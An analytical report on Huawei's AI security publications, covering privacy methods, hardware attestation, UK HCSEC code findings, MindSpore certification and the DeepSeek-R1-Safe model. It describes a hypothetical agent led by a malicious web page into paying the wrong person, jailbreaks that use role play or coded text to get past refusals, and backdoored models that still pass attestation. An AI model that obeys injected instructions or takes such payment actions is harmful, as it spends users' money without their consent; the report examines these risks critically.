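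A survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question shows how this works. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes say "yes" 75 percent of the time, and everyone else says it 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a neighbour's true answer was yes could be at most 75 percent sure after hearing the reply. The researchers can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40 percent of people say "yes", that share is about 30 percent, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4.

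With an ε of 0.1, the suspicion could rise only from 50 to 52.5 percent. With an ε of 8, it could rise to 99.97 percent, which is hardly any protection. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore told its customers very little. Huawei gave no value in 2019, and it overstated the guarantee by writing that attackers "cannot obtain any user's personal information" from the results, when differential privacy only limits what they can learn.

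The 2019 paper adds two methods for organisations that want to use data without handing it over. One is federated learning, which could let ten hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. Those changes can still reveal something about the patients, so Huawei recommends extra safeguards against dishonest participants.

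The other method is learning from encrypted data. Some forms of encryption let a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. For example, it can add the encrypted versions of 3 and 4, and anyone with the key can decrypt the result as 7.

By 2025, Huawei was less optimistic about federated learning and about homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. It wrote that with both methods it is hard to balance privacy against performance and communication overhead. It also conceded that conventional methods cannot process encrypted data efficiently enough for large language models, so cloud services have to work on unencrypted data. Huawei still includes both methods in its security design, but it now relies mainly on hardware.

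### How a customer can check what the cloud is running

A cloud provider may promise not to record its users' data, but Huawei admits that outsiders usually have no technical way to check. Its 2025 infrastructure paper addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. In 2019, Huawei only hoped to build one around its Ascend chips. In the 2025 design, the chip keeps the user's input, the model's parameters and the intermediate results in private memory, and clears that memory before serving another user.

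The customer still needs to know that the protected area is running the right program. Remote attestation is meant to prove this. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse encrypted scans in Huawei's cloud:

1. The hospital prepares its program and records the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. When the protected area starts, Huawei's software calculates the hash of the program it has loaded and stores it in a security module.
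3. The program creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It then obtains a signed document that contains the hash and the public key.
4. The program sends this document and the encrypted scans to Huawei's key management service, which checks the signature and the hospital's access rules.
5. If everything matches, the service decrypts the scans and encrypts them again with the public key. Only the program in the protected area has the private key to read them.

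If an administrator had secretly installed a version that copied the scans, its hash would be different and the service would not decrypt them. This is better than a written promise because the hospital can set the condition in advance.

The hospital still has to trust Huawei at nearly every step. Huawei designs the card that the system's security depends on, writes the software that measures the program, runs the authority behind the signatures and operates the service that checks them. A chip maker that kept a copy of the signing keys, or designed its chip to report false hashes, could produce a valid-looking document for the wrong program. The hospital could check the document without Huawei's service, but the check would still rely on Huawei's signature.

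Users of other companies' secure hardware also have to trust the manufacturer. The risk is smaller when one company makes the chip and another runs the cloud, because a dishonest cloud operator cannot by itself forge the chip's report. Huawei plans to spread the keys and measurements over several pieces of hardware, so a fault in one does not compromise the rest. This would protect customers from Huawei only if someone else controlled some of that hardware.

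Attestation also proves only which program is running, not that the program is safe. A model with a backdoor still has a valid hash. The more Huawei restricts its own access to customers' data, the less it can notice misuse, which makes checks before a sale more important.

### Language models and agents

Huawei's list gives only the title and date of its 2024 paper, so the documents from 2025 are a better guide to how the company now treats language models.

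In the infrastructure paper, Huawei treats a language model mainly as valuable property. Its design encrypts the model's files in storage and in transit, and only computers that pass attestation can load them. Another method scrambles the model's parameters and ties them to a particular chip, so a stolen copy will not run elsewhere. Huawei says the loss of speed is around 5 percent, but does not describe the test.

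When a phone cannot handle a request to Celia, Huawei's assistant, the phone encrypts the request with a one-time key and sends it to a cloud computer that has passed attestation. A relay helps hide where the request came from. These measures should make it harder for Huawei's staff to read what people ask, if the hardware works as described.

Huawei's 2025 rules for training data are more specific than anything in the 2019 paper. Staff must verify the data's sources, scan it for personal information and copyright problems, and delete or disguise personal details that the project doesn't need. The company also records which datasets went into which models, so engineers can find the models affected by a poisoned or unlawful dataset. They may have to retrain those models to remove its influence. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Evaluate and Protect the Safety of Pangu Models?* (2025) lists similar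 protections, including data masking, encryption and audits, for Pangu, Huawei's own family of models.

Tang's slides also add a step missing from the 2019 paper's section on verification. Huawei now names "independent verification" as one of its principles for AI and assigns it to ICSL, its own security laboratory. ICSL may be independent of the product teams, but it is not independent of the company.

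None of this hardware stops prompt injection, because a protected computer will still run a model that is following an attacker's instructions. The danger is greater with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment app. The infrastructure paper mentions agents only in passing.

A joint white paper, also from September 2025, is entirely about AI agents. Huawei issued it with China Telecom, a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, Ant Group, Tsinghua University and others, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). The paper follows an agent through four stages: perceiving its surroundings, planning, learning and remembering, and carrying out the task. It recommends 33 measures and divides responsibility among the technical layers and the parties involved. It is impossible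 to tell which measures Huawei proposed because the paper has so many contributors.

Responsibility is harder to divide for an agent than for the city's cameras. The city decides whom its system looks for, but an agent's user sets only a goal and leaves the steps to the agent. If the agent reads a malicious web page and pays the wrong person, the user did not choose the payment, the developer may not have foreseen it and the chip worked correctly. Huawei's 2018 advice to separate the model from the part that acts would help. The user could approve each payment, but that would make the agent less convenient.

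## How did outside observers respond?

The most detailed outside judgments of Huawei cover its products and customers rather than its AI papers. These judgments are still relevant to the papers because Huawei offers its existing security processes as a basis for its AI.

### Reception of the papers

Articles on the papers relied heavily on Huawei's own staff. For example, Verdict relied on Bao Feng, and GovInsider relied on Suffolk. These articles brought Huawei's ideas to more people, but they are not independent assessments of those ideas.

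Thailand's digital government agency hosts Huawei's own announcement about the 2018 paper, but hosting it is not an official endorsement. In the announcement, Huawei invites readers to its security summit on 11 October 2018 and claims that its detection of evasion attacks through mutation testing has "industry-leading accuracy, applicability, and practicability". If this is the method from the study that Shield Lab helped to fund, it produces many false alarms, which makes its practicability doubtful.

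In September 2019, Huawei asked standards bodies for new AI standards. A working group of China's national committee for information security standards produced a white paper on that subject, dated October 2019. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the industry ministry, put it on its website. The paper (CESI 2019) lists China's AI security standards and describes work by Chinese technology companies and IBM. Huawei's paper probably didn't prompt it, because the two came out so close together. They share some vocabulary. The preface to the CESI paper cites Xi Jinping's call for the "security, reliability, and control" of AI, and the first of Huawei's seven objectives is "system security and controllability". Both papers probably drew on the language of Chinese policy.

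### What British examiners found

The best independent evidence on Huawei's engineering comes from the centre in Banbury. Huawei owns the centre, but the people who work there need the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checks every year that Huawei's headquarters does not interfere. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chairs the centre's Oversight Board, and a senior Huawei executive is the deputy chair.

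The Board published its findings in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* and in its 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports. Each covers the previous year's work. All four were unanimous, so Huawei's representative agreed to them.

| Report | Products evaluated | Main finding | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own software | Limited assurance |
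| 2019 | 39 | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 | Significantly more issues than the year before | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 24 | Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported | No overall improvement in quality |

"Limited assurance" means the Board could only partly reassure the government that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment. The NCSC attributed the rise in vulnerabilities in the 2020 report to more effective examiners and some badly written components, not to a further decline in quality.

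Examiners read source code, the text that programmers write, but a base station runs a binary, the machine code that a build process produces from that source code. If the examiners build the source code and get a different binary, they can't be sure that they have inspected the software in use. Huawei analysed four products from different parts of the company and found that none had a repeatable build process. After much work, the Oversight Board reported success with one product, but a year later no British operator had been able to deploy that version.

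The examiners also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The earlier version had 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases. The later version had six, but its code still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The Oversight Board also raised a more troubling possibility, that some developers might be deliberately hiding poor code instead of fixing it. Programmers often copy data with a function called memcpy, which does not check whether the data fits in the space provided. If the data is too long, an attacker may be able to overwrite other parts of the memory and take control of the machine. Huawei's coding rules called for safer functions that check the length, but on a circuit board that handled outside traffic,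 about 11 percent of the direct calls to such copying functions still went to unsafe versions. In some of the source code, a function with "SAFE" in its name called the unsafe one and ignored the limit on length, so a manager who checked the code by searching for the names of safe functions would have missed the problem.

In 2019, the examiners found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei's repairs introduced another major fault, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code. Huawei did better in 2020, repairing every vulnerability that the centre reported and supplying eight product builds that matched their source code. But the Oversight Board found that the centre kept discovering similar problems, so Huawei was repairing individual faults without yet changing the practices that produced them.

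### Did the inspections support Suffolk's case?

Suffolk presented the inspections as proof of openness. "We stand naked every year before the UK government security people," he told Computer Weekly in 2019. He said officials wanted better software engineering in "some of our old products" and that Huawei would present a high-level plan to the government that June. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei called the findings "vital input" for its improvement programme.

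The Board's reports partly support him. They present the discovery of faults as a sign that the arrangement was working and record the NCSC's view that Chinese state interference did not cause the faults.

But Suffolk's answer made the problem sound smaller than it was. The newer base-station software had the same faults as the old products, and the NCSC thought it highly likely that products the centre had not yet examined would have new ones. Huawei was also very slow to improve after its faults were exposed. British officials first demanded in 2010 that it keep proper track of the code and tools behind each product. When the centre described many of the remaining problems in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings, which is hard to reconcile with Suffolk's assurance to members of parliament that Huawei wanted people to find things.

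The $2 billion was weaker evidence than Suffolk suggested. In March 2019, the Oversight Board described it as no more than a proposed initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. Huawei cited the same sum in its AI paper six months later. By 2020, the Oversight Board knew of significant vulnerabilities in a product that had already gone through the programme.

The NCSC's view on state interference does not rule out future spying. Julian Lewis, who then chaired the House of Commons Defence Committee, asked the Oxford professor Andrew Martin about backdoors that look like ordinary faults. Martin agreed that whoever builds a system is better placed to know about such backdoors, according to Lewis's *Science and Technology Committee inquiry with HCDC chairman participating Huawei extracts*. Careless code makes a deliberate fault harder to spot among hundreds of accidental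 ones.

Huawei responded selectively to the 2021 report. Its reply to the trade magazine Capacity quoted the Board's praise, including the word "remarkable", according to *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. The Board had used that word about replacing outdated circuit boards during the pandemic. The government then published no new report for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The delay weakened Suffolk's argument, which depends on outsiders being able to see the results, although Huawei may not have been responsible for it.

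These reports cover Huawei's telecoms equipment, not its AI. Huawei's teams worked so differently that the NCSC warned it could not assume its findings applied to the company's other products. The findings therefore don't show that Huawei's AI software has the same faults, but they weaken the 2019 paper's advice to manage AI risks through existing processes, because those processes were not working reliably in the products outsiders knew best.

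### What did the laboratory test in MindSpore?

MindSpore 1.9, part of Huawei's AI software, passed an outside evaluation and received a Common Criteria certificate under the Dutch scheme in April 2024. The entry *Huawei MindSpore 1.9* in the sec-certs certificate database gives the expiry date as April 2029. The certificate's assurance level is EAL4+, on a scale from 1 to 7 that shows how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is.

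Brown (2024) reports in *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* that the laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, repeated all of Huawei's tests and added its own. Its six weeks of testing included attacks on MindSpore's protected models with adversarial examples made by other software. The laboratory found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

The evaluation, however, covered only two functions, making adversarial examples and hardening image-recognition models against them. It did not cover ordinary training and use of models, the main purposes of such a framework. In the security target, Huawei named evasion as the only threat and assumed that developers would use trustworthy training data, so the certificate offers no assurance against poisoning. The laboratory also confirmed that MindSpore met a category of AI requirements that Huawei had to define itself for the evaluation.

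The security target shows how much the hardening helped. The table gives the share of images that two small models classified correctly. Huawei attacked the models by changing the pixels in five small steps, each chosen to push the model towards a mistake, and used adversarial training as the defence.

| Model and images | Normal images before hardening | Attacked images before | Attacked images after | Normal images after |
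|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 11.5% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| ResNet50, colour photographs | 94.9% | 0% | 43.6% | 83.5% |

The defence worked well on digits. On photographs, the hardened model still misjudged more than half of the attacked images and made over three times as many mistakes on normal images as before hardening. Huawei's figures contradict its 2018 claim that adversarial training improves accuracy as well as robustness.

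The pass mark was even lower, since MindSpore could meet the requirement for attacked images if the hardened photograph model classified about 35 percent of them correctly. A buyer who saw only the certificate might expect much stronger protection.

MindSpore's developers also describe a check on a finished service, Huawei Cloud's tool for reading text in images, and report that it passed AIC4, a German set of criteria for AI services in the cloud. In their tests, a model that locates text was only 66 percent accurate under attack, and they say their methods identify adversarial examples with over 95 percent accuracy. Testing this tool is closer to testing what customers use than a test on handwritten digits is, but the developers reported the results themselves. As with Bao's 96 percent, a buyer would also need to know how often the detector flags normal images.

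### Who judges how customers use the technology?

Such tests cannot determine whether Huawei should sell a product to a particular customer. British MPs asked Suffolk that question on 10 June 2019, during an inquiry into telecommunications infrastructure (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019).

The MPs asked how he would feel if Huawei's equipment helped a government carry out another crackdown like the one in Tiananmen Square. Suffolk replied that Huawei aimed to understand and comply with the law, and that "it's for others to make judgments", as TechCentral reported. They also asked about Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the committee's chairman, Norman Lamb, said the authorities had locked up 1.5 million people. Suffolk said that Huawei had contracts with other companies there and had provided technology and services to its partners.

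Lamb suggested that this made Huawei "amoral". "It's not that we care or don't care," Suffolk answered, adding that governments had a sovereign duty to decide right and wrong. Lewis compared Suffolk's reasoning with that of the manufacturers of Nazi gas chambers and, according to Computer Weekly's *MP brands Huawei exec a 'moral vacuum' as operators demand 5G clarity*, called him a "moral vacuum".

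Suffolk's position has some merit, since Huawei operates under many governments and few voters would want a foreign telecoms company to override their laws. But it fails when the government itself is doing the harm, which was the case the MPs were asking about.

Suffolk's position also conflicts with the pledge to refuse malicious requests, which Huawei published three months later under the name of his office. The pledge requires Huawei to judge which requests are malicious, but Suffolk wanted to leave that judgment to others. The two positions are compatible only if "malicious" means "illegal". In that case, the pledge would not protect anyone from surveillance that local law allows.

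In December 2020, the surveillance research firm IPVM and The Washington Post reported that Huawei had tested face-recognition software that could flag Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people at the centre of the allegations about Xinjiang. Huawei said that it was only a test and had seen no real-world application. Testing the software does not show that Huawei sold it, and the reports did not prove that police had used it through Huawei. Still, a supplier that tests such a function knows what it is for, so it can't reasonably leave the whole question of purpose to the deployer, as the shared responsibility model does.

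### A "safe" model

In September 2025, Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a language model that followed the Chinese government's judgment about acceptable speech. Huawei and Zhejiang University made it by modifying R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and trained it on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Baptista, who covered the announcement for Reuters, reported that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the work.

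Chinese regulators require public AI models to reflect "socialist values", so Huawei's list of harmful material included "politically sensitive content" alongside toxic speech and incitement to illegal activities. A high score could mean that the model refuses to encourage crime, refuses to discuss Chinese politics, or both. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Model ‘Nearly 100% Successful’ at Avoiding Controversial Topics* treated the project as censorship, which fits the political part of the test but not the part about crime.

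Huawei said the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harmful requests, but that the success rate fell to 40 percent when testers disguised the requests through role play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei put the overall figure at 83 percent, which it said was 8 to 15 percent better than the original R1 and a model from Alibaba. It also said the changes reduced the model's general performance by less than 1 percent.

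The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of requests. If it is a simple average over all of them, about 72 percent were undisguised, because 0.72 × 100 + 0.28 × 40 is about 83. Equal numbers of each kind would have given 70 percent. An attacker can disguise every request, so 40 percent is the better guide to the model's security. On these figures, the model would block nearly every undisguised question on a forbidden topic but let most disguised ones through.
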